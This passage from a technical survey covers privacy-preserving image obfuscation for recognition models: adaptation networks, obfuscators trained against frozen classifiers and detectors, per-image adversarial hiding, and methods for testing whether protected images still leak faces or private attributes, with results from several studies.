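Instead of leaving the classifier to cope, developers can put a small *adaptation network* in front of it that turns the protected image into something easier to classify. The one that Madono and colleagues built handles photos of 32 × 32 pixels in 64 blocks. The key moves the blocks and gives each its own shuffling and inversion, but stays the same from photo to photo. The adaptation network has three parts:

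1. A separate small network for each of the 64 positions, which can learn to undo the scrambling of the block that always lands there.
2. A 64 × 64 matrix $U$ of learned weights, which recombines the 64 outputs and can learn to put the blocks back in order.
3. A layer that rearranges the result into a picture-like grid for the classifier.

Training minimises

$$L = L_{CE} + 0.001\,L_U + 0.1\,L_s .$$

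$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $L_s$ penalises differences between neighbouring values in the grid, since natural pictures are mostly smooth. For each row and column of $U$, $L_U$ adds up the absolute values and subtracts the square root of the sum of squares. A row (1, 0, 0) gives $1-1=0$, and (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives $1-0.71=0.29$. The penalty pushes $U$ towards one non-zero entry per row and column, as in a matrix that only reorders values.

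The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image. The middle column gives results with Tanaka's earlier adaptation network, which applies one small network to all blocks.

| Images | Classifier alone | With Tanaka's network | With the network of Madono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 96.70% | 95.64% | 85.32% |
| Tanaka scrambling | 94.94% | 94.49% | 87.28% |
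| Encryption-then-compression | 85.94% | 80.16% | 89.09% |
| Extended Tanaka scrambling | 67.10% | 48.39% | 83.06% |

Under the hardest scrambling, the new network raises accuracy by 16 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gain is 20 points, from 43.05% to 62.97%. But the network also lowers accuracy on original images by 11 points, and extended Tanaka scrambling lowers it by only another two, so most of the remaining loss comes from the network's design.

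An adaptation network that doesn't match the scrambling method can reduce accuracy. Tanaka's network assumes that all blocks share one key. When they don't, adding it lowers the classifier's accuracy from 67.10% to 48.39%. Testing the classifier with and without the network reveals this problem.

The adaptation network also weakens privacy. Madono and colleagues concede that the service can study it to work out the scrambling. If training succeeds, the 64 small networks and the matrix $U$ amount to an approximate key, stored on the server of the service that the key was meant to keep out.

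### Training the model and the obfuscator together

In Wu and colleagues' adversarial training, the task model trains on protected images while the obfuscator is still changing. Because the two models can adapt to each other, joint training can keep accuracy high under strong protection.

An obfuscator and a recognition model trained together work only with each other. Leroux, Verbelen and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Aware Offloading of Deep Neural Networks*, point out this drawback in an earlier method that alters faces in video, and trained their own obfuscator around an unchanged classifier instead. If someone breaks the obfuscator and the owner replaces it, the owner must replace the task model at the same time. During training, a drop in the task loss may also reflect a temporary fit between the two networks that the next round undoes.

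Researchers judge the finished obfuscator with a new classifier rather than the one trained jointly with it. *Balancing Privacy and Action Performance* (2025) follows this standard protocol. It keeps the obfuscator fixed, trains an action recogniser on its output and reports the recogniser's accuracy on protected test videos. If the new classifier does much worse than the original one, the protected images hold less usable information than the joint training suggested. The new classifier's accuracy is also the relevant measure for anyone else who receives the images.

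### Copying a model that sees the originals

The owner often has the originals during training and gives them up only afterwards. Developers can use them through distillation, in which a *student* network learns to reproduce the answers of a *teacher*. A frozen teacher receives the original $x$ and gives each class $k$ a probability $t_k(x)$. The student receives the protected version $x'$ and gives probabilities $s_k(x')$. Training minimises

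$$-\sum_k t_k(x)\,\log s_k(x').$$

The procedure needs no labels, and the teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label does. If the teacher gives 70% to sawing, 25% to sanding and 5% to gluing, the student also learns which actions look alike. Hukkelås and Lindseth mention an action-recognition study that proposed a form of distillation to reduce the damage done by obscured faces.

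Distillation fails when the teacher's answer depends on detail that the protected image lacks. The student then learns the average of the teacher's answers for images that look the same after protection, so its probabilities are spread more evenly across the classes. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, so it still has to be tested against true labels. Distillation needs pairs of original and protected images, so the owner of the images has to run it or trust someone else with the originals.

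The retrieval study by Chen and colleagues (not the team behind PASS) suggests that adaptation may not help at all. Their system helps police in Baden-Württemberg search a database of closed cases for similar identity documents, which must be anonymised before storage. It builds on DINOv2, a model that learns without labels by training a student network to match its description of one part of an image to a teacher network's description of another. Chen and colleagues tried three combinations of input: large parts from originals with small parts from anonymised versions, the reverse, and anonymised versions for both. The teacher receives only the large parts.

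The unadapted model, trained on originals, returned the results closest to those before anonymisation. But the design favours this model, because "correct" meant the top 5% of results that the same model had returned on the originals. A retrained model that found equally good matches in a different order would score lower. The study shows that retraining changes a system's behaviour more than leaving it alone does, which may matter to an investigator who wants the same results as last year. It doesn't show that the retrained models are worse at finding similar documents.

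### What retraining costs

People often can't tell what protected images show, so the owner must have the training images labelled before protecting them, and the labellers see everything the scheme is meant to hide. Class labels stay valid after any transformation, but if a scheme moves blocks of the image, the boxes drawn around objects must move with them.

Every new filter, strength or key may need another training run. One classification run takes Ranke and colleagues about 1.4 hours, so comparing three filters at five strengths would take 21 hours. Larger experiments take much longer. Yang and colleagues report one to seven days for each ImageNet experiment, and Chen and colleagues trained 57 large models to compare three filters on three collections. The owner can't reliably save runs by testing a small network and extrapolating, because findings on network size conflict. Hukkelås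 and Lindseth found that larger networks lost more performance on COCO, while two of the studies that Chen and colleagues summarise found larger ones more robust.

Some schemes also add work for the client. Raynal and colleagues make new mixtures for each of 20 passes over 22,800 photos, so the client has to upload 456,000 protected images.

Retraining on heavily protected images also means giving up pretrained models, which learned from millions or billions of natural photos that nobody will collect again in scrambled form. Pretraining raised the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' scene classifier by 18 points, more than many of the accuracy losses that papers attribute to the protection itself.

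An organisation that retrains an approved model has to test the new one class by class. Blurring faces in training and test pictures lowered top-5 accuracy by 0.4 points across all ImageNet classes, but by 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas, which people hold in front of their faces. Accuracy also changed in classes with hardly any faces. Counting only the network's first guess, it fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies. The two breeds look so alike that the network's choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and retraining shifted it towards huskies.

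The tests should also check how much the model relies on the background. *StablePrivacy* reports 77.50% accuracy on UCF-101 actions with generated bodies, against 81.31% on the original videos. It suggests that much of this accuracy may come from the background, since a green pitch strongly suggests cricket or golf. With only the people left in the picture, accuracy was 35.74%. A model like this would pass an ordinary accuracy test but fail in a workshop where every action takes place in front of the same wall.

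## Protecting images without changing the recognition model

An organisation that has already tested and approved a recognition model may prefer not to retrain it, because retraining requires new training runs and new checks. It can keep the model fixed and adjust the protected images until the model classifies them correctly. This works because a neural network responds to patterns that people hardly notice and is unaffected by much of what they see, so two pictures that look entirely different to a person can produce the same output.

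Developers can look for such pictures by training an obfuscator once and running every picture through it, which takes milliseconds per picture and suits live video. They can also optimise each picture separately, which is slower and suits stored collections.

### Training an obfuscator through a frozen model

Developers can use a frozen recognition model to train an obfuscator. In ordinary training, they compute the error at the model's output, work backwards through its layers to find how each parameter affected the error, and adjust the parameters. The same calculation also shows how each input pixel affected the error. When the model is frozen, developers continue the calculation back through the pixels into the obfuscator and adjust only the obfuscator's parameters.

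De Coninck, Wang and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Visual Analysis*, used this method in 2024 to detect pedestrians in street video. Write $D$ for the deobfuscator, an attack model that tries to rebuild the original frame. The obfuscator trains to minimise

$$L_O = \alpha_{\text{obj}}\,L_T\big(T(O(X)),U\big) \;-\; \alpha_{\text{rec}}\,\lVert X - D(O(X))\rVert^2 ,$$

where both weights were 1. The two networks train in turns for 30 passes through the data, and the developers then discard the deobfuscator.

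The second term rewards the loss of any detail, so nobody has to label private attributes. But it weights every pixel equally, however sensitive the content. A face that fills 1% of the frame contributes only a small part of the error, so the obfuscator can increase the error more by distorting the walls and pavement.

The finished network has about 40,000 parameters and processes a frame in 5.5 milliseconds on a small computer, compared with 19 milliseconds for the fastest detector they timed. The table gives results for one campus camera. The first column measures how closely the frozen detector's results on protected frames match its results on the originals. The second measures how well new attack models, trained on protected pictures of people, recognise attributes such as age, sex and clothing, where chance is 50%.

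| Treatment | People detected (average precision) | Attributes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76.9% |
| Blur | 87.5 | 73.2% |
| Pixelation | 91.2 | 72.6% |
| People replaced by generated ones | 93.6 | 63.6% |
| Learned obfuscator | 89.3 | 57.2% |

The learned obfuscator hid much more than blur for about the same loss of detections. On a different dataset, attackers still reached 66.5%.

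Accuracy on protected images depends strongly on the privacy weight. Ito, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Image Transformation Network for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks and Its Security Evaluation*, trained an obfuscator for a fixed classifier of small photos in 100 classes. The classifier scored 67.9% on the original images. On protected images it scored 70.8% at a weight of 0.005, 42.9% at 0.05, and 1%, which is chance, at 0.1. Ito and colleagues attribute the rise above 67.9% to the obfuscator's extra parameters. This suggests that the obfuscator, which was trained on the class labels, did part of the classifying itself. An image owner with such an obfuscator may not need the remote model at all.

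### Three industrial tasks

In their factory study, De Coninck and colleagues, from Ghent University and the Belgian research centre Flanders Make, applied the method to three tasks. Besides the lifting videos, they used 395 frames of planks on a conveyor belt and 1,800 frames from driverless warehouse trucks. They kept YOLOv11 frozen throughout, although they had first trained a version of it to find planks.

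The learned obfuscator gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than blur in all three tasks. In the warehouse, detecting people first and blurring only them never reached the obfuscator's privacy level, about 8 out of 10 on the PerceptAnon scale. The obfuscator worked best on the ergonomics task, which De Coninck and colleagues attribute to that task's larger dataset and fixed cameras. The trucks' cameras move, so the obfuscator has to handle more varied views.

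As with the planks, the obfuscator reduced accuracy more for small, distant people in the warehouse than for large ones, but the difference was smaller.

The truck maker, one of the industrial partners, cares more about missed people than about false alarms, because the truck could hit a missed person, while a false alarm only slows it. It needs reliable detection within 6 to 8 metres, the distance for safe braking, and at least 10 to 15 frames per second. The loss of accuracy on distant people may therefore be tolerable, but mean average precision doesn't show how many nearby people the system misses.

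The woodworking partner had abandoned an earlier camera project because workers objected. Since the obfuscator reduces accuracy somewhat, the partner asked whether blurring only the people would be enough. De Coninck and colleagues answered that the blur can cover planks next to a worker and that anyone the detector misses stays visible, but they hadn't compared the two approaches on this question. The partner also wanted adjustable privacy levels and support for images larger than 640 × 640 pixels, which the obfuscator can't yet handle.

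Protecting the whole frame hid too much for the ergonomics firm, because the tools and workstation height, which a full assessment needs, disappeared along with the worker's face. The firm suggested showing workers the protected video live at their workstations so they could check what the cameras collect.

Other companies want to hide their tools, because a visible machine or component can reveal trade secrets. De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *Securing workers and workspaces*, built an obfuscator for this purpose. For each pixel it outputs a value and a noise level, and training rewards strong noise. Noise on the worker's joints would raise the task loss, so the network puts most of the noise in the background. With this obfuscator, the frozen pose model scored 0.78 at privacy level 8.0, compared with 0.62 at level 4.9 with the older one.

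They then tested whether a detector could find three tools in the protected frames. A detector trained on ordinary frames scored 0.01, but one trained on protected frames scored 0.67, compared with 0.89 for original frames. The protected frames still contained information about the tools, but the existing model could barely use it.

The ergonomic scores also changed more than one would expect from the pose score. On a scale from 1 to 10, the risk score from protected video differed from the original by 1.46 points on average. Only 53% of postures stayed in the same risk category, out of four, and in 5% of cases the system could not compute a score. The score for one worker in a deep forward bend was eight points too low. De Coninck and colleagues consider the assessments largely viable, but most postures in the data were low or medium risk, so always guessing the more common of those two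 categories might match the original almost as often. The high scores, which an employer needs to find dangerous lifts, were the least accurate.

### Changing the features inside a frozen model

Developers can also protect images partway through the model. *Deep Poisoning* (Guo, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme for companies that want to pool training data without showing each other illegal or disturbing pictures. The scheme splits a trained classifier into a front half, which turns a picture into features, and a back half, which turns features into a class. Each company inserts its own small private module between the halves. The module is trained so that the back half still classifies correctly but a picture rebuilt from the features looks unlike the original.

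Accuracy on 500 ImageNet classes fell only from 79.39% to 78.88%. The similarity between rebuilt and original pictures fell from 0.67 to 0.007, where 1 means identical. The companies can combine their features because every module produces features that fit the same back half. One company with few pictures scored 13.5% when it trained alone and 61.6% when it added the features of three others.

The reconstruction models in these tests had learned to reverse only the front half, not the module. Anyone who obtained the module could use it to make matching pairs of pictures and altered features, then train a better attack on them. Guo and colleagues accept this and tell each company to keep its module secret. The module therefore acts like a key, but there is no proof that an attacker can't get around it.

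### Optimising each image

*Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents Adversarial Visual Information Hiding (AVIH), which turns a picture into something like coloured noise that a frozen model still recognises as the original. AVIH changes the picture completely while keeping the model's answer, whereas the usual attack on a classifier changes a picture slightly to get a different answer.

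The owner first trains a *key model*, a network that reproduces whatever picture it receives. The owner then starts from a random image $x'$ and adjusts its pixels step by step to minimise

$$L = \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2 + \lambda L_v(x') + \mu\,\lVert x - G(x')\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the frozen model and $G$ the key model.

- The first term keeps the frozen model's features close to those of the original $x$. For classification, Su and colleagues instead maximise the score of the class that the model chose for the original.
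- $L_v$ adds up the pixel values in each small overlapping block and penalises differences between the sums. This removes outlines, and it also stops anyone from averaging the blocks to get a small copy of the picture, as is possible with shuffled pixels.
- The last term makes the key model turn $x'$ back into the original, so the owner can recover the picture later.

On CIFAR-10, a frozen ResNet-50 scored 95.53% on originals and 95.28% on protected images. A network retrained on scrambled images scored 91.53% on those and 11.00% on originals, so only the frozen model worked well on both. Four face-recognition models kept their accuracy to within 0.3 points when Su and colleagues protected every stored photo. The protection hides a person's appearance from people who open the file, but the service can still recognise the person, since that is the task.

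The weakness is in the term that makes recovery possible. Key models that start from different random parameters can't recover each other's pictures, but by default Su and colleagues protected a whole collection with one key. They found that an attacker with many pairs of original and protected pictures could learn to reverse that key's protection, and they recommended changing the key often.

*Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can rebuild faces without pairs of original and protected pictures, by training a substitute key model on the protected pictures alone. The model's output had to produce the same features in the frozen recognition model as the protected picture did, even after random cropping and flipping, and had to resemble public photos of other faces. The rebuilt faces were tested with a separate recognition model, set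 to accept 1% of false matches. It accepted 99.8% of true matches with original photos, 61% with faces rebuilt when 1% of the collection shared a key, 97% when 70% did, and 3.6% with random faces. Using a separate key for each picture would take away most of this attack's data, but each key is a neural network that the owner has to store.

### Correcting a blurred region

An image's owner may only need to hide a face or a number plate, and want the classifier to give the same answer afterwards. *Adaptive Image Anonymization in the Context of Image Classification with Neural Networks* (Shvai, Llanza Carmona and Nakib, 2023) solves this for a toll operator that classifies vehicles live from original pictures and stores anonymised copies. The operator can't account for a charge if the classifier assigns the stored copy a different class.

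The method blurs the private region and runs the classifier. If the class has changed, it computes how each pixel in the region affects the difference between the new prediction and the original one, then changes those pixels slightly to reduce that difference. It repeats this until the original class returns, for up to 100 steps. Pixels outside the region never change.

Shvai and colleagues made the test hard by blurring the 50 × 50 patch that mattered most to the classifier in each of 100,000 ImageNet pictures. The blur changed the predictions of four convolutional networks on 10% to 16% of the pictures, and those of a vision transformer on 6%. The correction restored every original prediction, in about two steps on average. Blurring faces and license plates changed the predicted class of 725 out of 401,879 toll pictures, and the correction restored all 725, 680 of them in a single step.

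Despite this perfect record, the corrected pictures may not contain the evidence for the class. When Shvai and colleagues filled the patch with a single value, which removes everything in it, the correction still restored all but one of the 23,207 answers that had changed for one network. The method used the classifier's original answer to guide its changes to the pixels, so it wrote that answer into the patch. The corrected picture therefore reproduces the classifier's mistakes too, which suits an audit of past decisions but makes the picture poor evidence of what the vehicle was.

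The correction uses only the blurred picture, the classifier and its original prediction, so it can't add anything about the face or plate beyond what that prediction reveals, which is very little with five vehicle classes. It doesn't remove detail that survives the blur, however, so an owner should fill the region with one value instead if the correction can still restore the original prediction.

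### Dependence on one model

All these methods depend on how one particular model responds, and another model may respond differently. Leroux and colleagues tested this in 2018 on CIFAR-10 by training an obfuscator for each of five frozen classifiers, then running each obfuscator's output through all five. The classifiers' accuracy on the original images was between 93.4% and 95.2%, compared with 10% for chance. Two of the classifiers, ResNet-18 A and B, have the same design and training procedure but started from different random parameters.

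| Obfuscator trained for | ResNet-18 A | ResNet-18 B | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 A | 89.8% | 53.8% | 36.0% | 30.6% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-18 B | 72.6% | 90.0% | 46.7% | 34.7% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 54.9% | 90.2% | 29.1% | 44.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.0% | 74.0% | 66.3% | 90.5% | 41.5% |
| VGG19 | 25.8% | 20.0% | 20.2% | 13.0% | 89.3% |

Protecting the images lowered accuracy by about five points with the intended classifier and by at least 19 with any other. Replacing ResNet-18 A with a second ResNet-18 trained separately lowered accuracy by 36 points. A provider who just repeats a model's training from scratch could therefore break every obfuscator built for the old version.

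Images protected for one detector can also work poorly with others. De Coninck and colleagues built a pedestrian obfuscator for the detector Faster R-CNN and scored detectors by how well their results agreed with Faster R-CNN's own detections. On one dataset, Faster R-CNN scored 89.6 and the closely related Mask R-CNN scored 92.7, but YOLOv8 scored 19.8 and RetinaNet, which has the same type of early layers as Faster R-CNN, scored only 5.0. Part of the drop may come from ordinary disagreement between detectors. Jang and colleagues tested AVIH and found that the intended face-recognition model accepted 98% of true matches with protected photos, while a second model accepted 15%.

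The effect of updating the recognition model depends on whether the original images are still available. A factory can train a new obfuscator and install it on its cameras, so the next day's video will fit the new model. A stored collection is harder to update. With AVIH, the owner can use the key to recover the pictures and protect them again. An operator who has corrected blurred pictures and deleted the originals can't recompute the old answers for a new classifier, although an audit may need only the record of the old class.

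### When to retrain and when to freeze

Training a transformation against a frozen model requires access to the model's parameters, because developers have to pass the error signal back through it. None of the methods described here work with a commercial service that returns only answers. In that case, the image owner can use mild fixed filters or ask the provider to retrain the model on protected images.

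If the model's parameters are available, freezing the model is better than retraining it when it also has to handle ordinary pictures, when changing it would require a new approval, or when the owner has too few labelled pictures to retrain a large network. The owner should specify the model's version in the contract and test a sample of protected images before accepting any update. Training one obfuscator against several frozen models might make it less dependent on any one of them, but none of these studies tried it.

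Retraining is better when several recipients will use the images with different models, when the provider often updates its model, or when the images are already scrambled and the originals are unavailable. It also suits strong protection, where a frozen model may fail to use information that a retrained one could. The owner can measure how much accuracy retraining recovers by training a copy of the model on the obfuscator's output.

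## Testing whether the content is hidden

Developers can also train the copy of the task model to predict a private attribute, which shows how much an attacker can recover. This is the most informative privacy test but takes a lot of work, so they usually start with easier ones. A scheme that fails an easier test is unsafe, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### What people can see

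The first test is to show protected images to people and ask what they see. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for doing this, used there on pictures that attackers had rebuilt from a classifier's training signals. For everyday objects, each person picks a class from a list of 20 that includes the right one, or answers "none". Few people can name a stranger or a dog breed, so for these each person sees an original next to a rebuilt picture and says whether the two match. Some pairs don't match, to catch people who always say yes. Five people judge every picture, and the majority answer is used.

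A test of whether an image hides private information has to ask viewers about that information. *FLUID* (2025) presents a method for replacing faces with invented ones, along with a test in which 25 graduate students judged whether each face had been processed. They picked out 38% of FLUID's faces, the lowest share among the methods compared. This shows that the faces look natural, but the test didn't measure whether somebody who knows the person would still recognise them.

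Tests with people show whether a colleague or guard who opens a file could recognize its content, but not whether software could. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on a distortion can recognize images distorted that way better than people can.

### Similarity measures and their blind spots

Many papers replace the human test with a formula that compares the original image with the protected image or an attacker's reconstruction. *LightSplit* (2026) uses the common measures MSE, PSNR and LPIPS. MSE, the mean squared error, averages the squared differences between pixels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $-10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$, so an error of 0.1 at every pixel gives a PSNR of 20. A lower PSNR means a worse match. LPIPS compares how a pretrained network's inner layers respond to the two images, and a higher LPIPS means that they look less alike.

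SSIM compares small windows $x$ and $y$ at the same place in the two images:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a test collection for action recognition, takes a lower SSIM to mean more privacy.

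A photographic negative has a lower SSIM with the original than random noise does, even though anyone can see what it shows. The negative reverses every deviation from the average, so $\sigma_{xy}$ is negative and so is the SSIM of any window with detail in it.

Sun and colleagues ranked 14 classifiers by how much their rebuilt pictures leaked, using the SSIM and LPIPS formulas and people's answers. Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. At 0.29, the SSIM and human rankings put two classifiers in the same order for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

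Sun and colleagues therefore trained their own measure, SemSim, on people's judgements. It follows those judgements more closely but needs labelled pictures to train on. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025) uses it to evaluate obfuscated images of factory workers. A classifier trained on the right categories can also substitute for people, but the test is weaker when the classifier is less accurate. A classifier with 82% test accuracy gave a rank correlation of 0.70, and one with 65% gave 0.50.

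Similarity scores averaged over a whole picture can also mislead. If a scheme alters only a face that fills 1% of the frame, SSIM stays close to 1 whether or not the face is recognisable. *PrivHAR-Bench* measures only the region around the person for this reason, and *LightSplit* adds scores that ignore black backgrounds.

Even when a similarity score is measured in the right region, it may have little to do with whether the secret is hidden. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) edits street photos so that an AI model can't work out where they were taken, and it counts a high SSIM as a good result because the photo still looks like the original. Its photos had an SSIM of 0.92, and an AI model placed 14.6% of them within half a kilometre of the true location. A rival method that spreads faint changes over the whole picture had a lower SSIM of 0.85, but the model placed 25.2% of its photos within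 that distance because the two methods changed different details.

### Rebuilding the original

To test whether an attacker can recover the original from a protected image, developers run a public image collection through the obfuscator, train a network to turn the protected images back into the originals, and try it on new images. When the filter's formula is known, as with blur, they can reverse it directly. Measuring the similarity between the protected image and the original doesn't show whether an attacker can recover the original.

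A privacy test must then check whether the rebuilt picture reveals the hidden information, for example with a recogniser trained on ordinary photos. *Fantômas* (2022) does this for faces by reversing the anonymisation and then running ordinary face recognition. It argues that retraining recognition systems on protected pictures may not be the best attack, because those systems were not designed for such pictures.

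Weak reconstruction attacks can make a defence look better than it is. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied the related problem of attacks that recover training photos from a trained classifier. Simple changes to the attack raised the rate at which models leaked faces by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increases were among the defences that had reported the strongest privacy. The measured rate also depended on which classifier judged the rebuilt faces.

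### Predicting private attributes

A scheme that prevents reconstruction can still reveal a person's sex, as in the DeepObfuscator experiments, so developers need to test each private attribute separately. They usually run an existing classifier on the protected images and check whether its accuracy drops.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) criticises this practice, which it found in most papers on anonymising faces and other biometric data. Its example is a fixed rearrangement of the blocks of a face photo. A recogniser trained on clear photos would probably fail on the rearranged ones, so the method would appear to give strong privacy although anyone can undo it. The paper also argues that the best model on clear data may not be the best attacker on anonymised data.

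*CLOAK* (2025), which obfuscates sensor recordings, tests privacy weakly because its attack model was trained only on the raw recordings. It also sets the chance level at one divided by the number of classes, which is right only when all classes are equally common.

*How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for hiding faces, averages its privacy score over several recognition models, because a developer can tune a method against a single model. This is better than using one model, but the average can be good even when one model still recognises the faces, and a real attacker would use that model.

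### Training a fresh attacker

An attacker can retrain a model on protected images, just as the task model is retrained to restore its accuracy. A low score for the attack model used to train the transformation, or for a model trained on ordinary images, is therefore weak evidence that the content is hidden.

A much stronger test is to train a fresh attacker, which Chen and colleagues, the team behind PASS, call a probing attack. They score an attack by its normalised accuracy gain:

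$$\text{gain}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Acc}-\text{Acc}_{\text{guess}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{guess}}}\right).$$

$\text{Acc}_{\text{guess}}$ is the accuracy of always naming the most common value, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on unprotected data. Against MaSS, one of the six methods tested, a fresh attacker identified a person's sex correctly 83.7% of the time. Accuracy was 57.0% for guessing and 98.0% on the original data, so the gain was (83.7 − 57.0)/(98.0 − 57.0), or 65.1%. The gain was 1.3% for the attack model that MaSS had trained against.

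This test used accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of 24 people, so the exact figures don't apply to images. The table gives the gain in percent. The last two columns are for the wanted task, recognising the activity.

| Method | Sex, own attacker | Sex, fresh attacker | Identity, own attacker | Identity, fresh attacker | Activity, model trained on originals | Activity, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
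| ADV | 14.2 | 62.9 | 7.3 | 37.3 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| GAP | 0.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 10.2 | 85.5 |
| MSDA | 0.0 | 65.4 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 93.0 |
| BDQ | 18.2 | 56.0 | 5.8 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 90.5 |
| PPDAR | 0.2 | 65.7 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| MaSS | 1.3 | 65.1 | 1.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 93.8 |

All six methods, including PPDAR, the later version of Wu and colleagues' method, failed in the same way. For five of the six, the activity model trained on original recordings also did little or no better than guessing until it was retrained. The zeros in that column clearly don't mean that the activity was hidden, yet a low score for an attack model is often taken to mean that the content is hidden.

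Chen and colleagues explain the gap with a short proof. Let $P(S\mid X')$ be the true probabilities of the secret given the protected data, and $P_\phi(S\mid X')$ the probabilities that the attack model assigns. If $I_\phi$ is the leak that this model detects, then

$$I(X';S)=I_\phi+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S\mid X')\,\|\,P_\phi(S\mid X')\big)\big].$$

The last term, which is never negative, is the part of the leak that the model misses. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the protected data completely reveal a yes-or-no secret but the model always assigns 50% to each answer, the model detects none of the leak and the last term is one bit. Training the obfuscator can lower $I_\phi$ either by hiding the secret or by making the model's predictions less accurate.

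The same team tested faces from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photos. The obfuscators had to hide a person's sex while preserving whether the person is smiling and looks young. Fresh attackers reached gains between 83.0% and 99.9% against the six methods, meaning they were right 92% to 99% of the time. The gain was 81.3% against SPAct, a method by Dave and colleagues that needs no privacy labels, and 94.5% against DP-Pix, which pixelates images and adds noise.

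The face results support a narrower conclusion than the sensor results. Chen and colleagues give no scores for the methods' own attackers on faces, so the size of the gap is unknown. Five of the six methods also kept about 90% or more of the gain for attributes they weren't told to keep, which suggests that they hardly changed the photos. A higher privacy weight might have hidden more but somewhat reduced task performance. GAP changed the photos a lot, with the gain for looking young down to 45.4%, but still leaked sex at 83.0%.

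### Replacing each sample with another

PASS, their own method, has no attack model in training. It replaces each sample with a different, real one. The developer first draws a set of 4,096 samples from the training data. For an input $x$, a network computes a list of numbers $f(x)$, and each candidate $x'$ has its own learned list $g(x')$. The probability of choosing $x'$ is

$$P(x'\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(x'))/0.01}}{\sum_{x''}e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(x''))/0.01}},$$

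where the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. Because of the division by 0.01, a candidate whose cosine is higher by 0.01 is 2.7 times as likely. The system draws one candidate at random and releases it.

Suppose the set has four photos, of a smiling man, a smiling woman, a serious man and a serious woman. If the input is a smiling man, PASS should release one of the two smiling photos with equal probability. The released photo then always shows the right expression, and the person in it is equally likely to be a man or a woman. Training encourages this with three terms. One spreads the people who share a private attribute over many replacements, another rewards replacements with the right task label, and the third keeps the choice for any single input narrow, so that other features of the original survive too.

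A newly trained attacker gains little because the system chooses the released picture from 4,096 candidates instead of making it from the original. That choice is the only information released about the original, and it carries at most 12 bits.

On the sensor data, the gain for sex and identity was 0, and it stayed at 0 when the attacker had twice as much data as the developer. The gain for activity was 98.1%. A frozen activity model did almost as well, at 97.6%, because the replacements are ordinary recordings. On faces, the gain was 4.9% for sex, 98.3% for smiling and 78.6% for looking young.

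PASS does much worse when a private attribute is related to the features it must keep. In four further tests on faces, it had to hide smiling as well as sex while keeping related features, such as high cheekbones. The gain for smiling was between 45.6% and 77.2%. Some of this is unavoidable, for the same reason as in the two-label example. The developer must also retrain PASS whenever the list of private attributes changes.

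The released photo shows a real person from the training data, who may not want to appear in place of strangers. The tests score each sample separately, so they don't show how much somebody could learn from a hundred replacements for photos of the same person. A replacement with the right label also can't be used to count the planks on a particular conveyor belt.

### An obfuscator that held up better

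Training against an attack model doesn't always fail so badly. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers of kinds not used in training also fail to rebuild pictures from its protected data. The data are features, the lists of numbers that the widely used model CLIP computes from a picture, rather than images. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP as their first stage. A phone might compute the features and send only those to a server, but an attacker who gets hold of unprotected features can feed them to an image generator and obtain a picture much like the original.

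TrustCLIP adds a small network after CLIP that alters its features. The network is trained to keep a classifier accurate while making the images that one frozen generator reconstructs from the features as wrong as possible. On a dataset of 397 scene categories, accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 82.8%. Athanasiou and colleagues then attacked the altered features in several ways. In the table, a higher PSNR means a more accurate reconstruction.

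| Attacker | PSNR, unprotected features | PSNR, protected features |
|---|---|---|
| Generator used in training | 13.58 | 10.62 |
| Same generator, retrained on protected features | | 11.04 |
| Larger generator, trained only on unprotected features | | 9.87 |
| Small decoder network of a different type | 14.40 | 13.77 |

The second row shows a proper fresh attack. Athanasiou and colleagues also tried larger versions of the attacker and up to ten times as much training, but the results barely improved. Their testing is more thorough than that in most papers.

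The other two rows are weaker evidence. The larger generator never trained on protected features, so it may have failed because of the same mismatch that makes an ordinary classifier fail on a scrambled photo. The small decoder did nearly as well on protected features as on unprotected ones. On DreamSim, a distance that is lower for pictures that look more alike, it scored 0.45 on protected features and 0.36 on unprotected ones. The generator scored 0.80 and 0.21. By either measure, a simple decoder with about 10 million parameters got closer to the originals than the attack that the defence had trained against.

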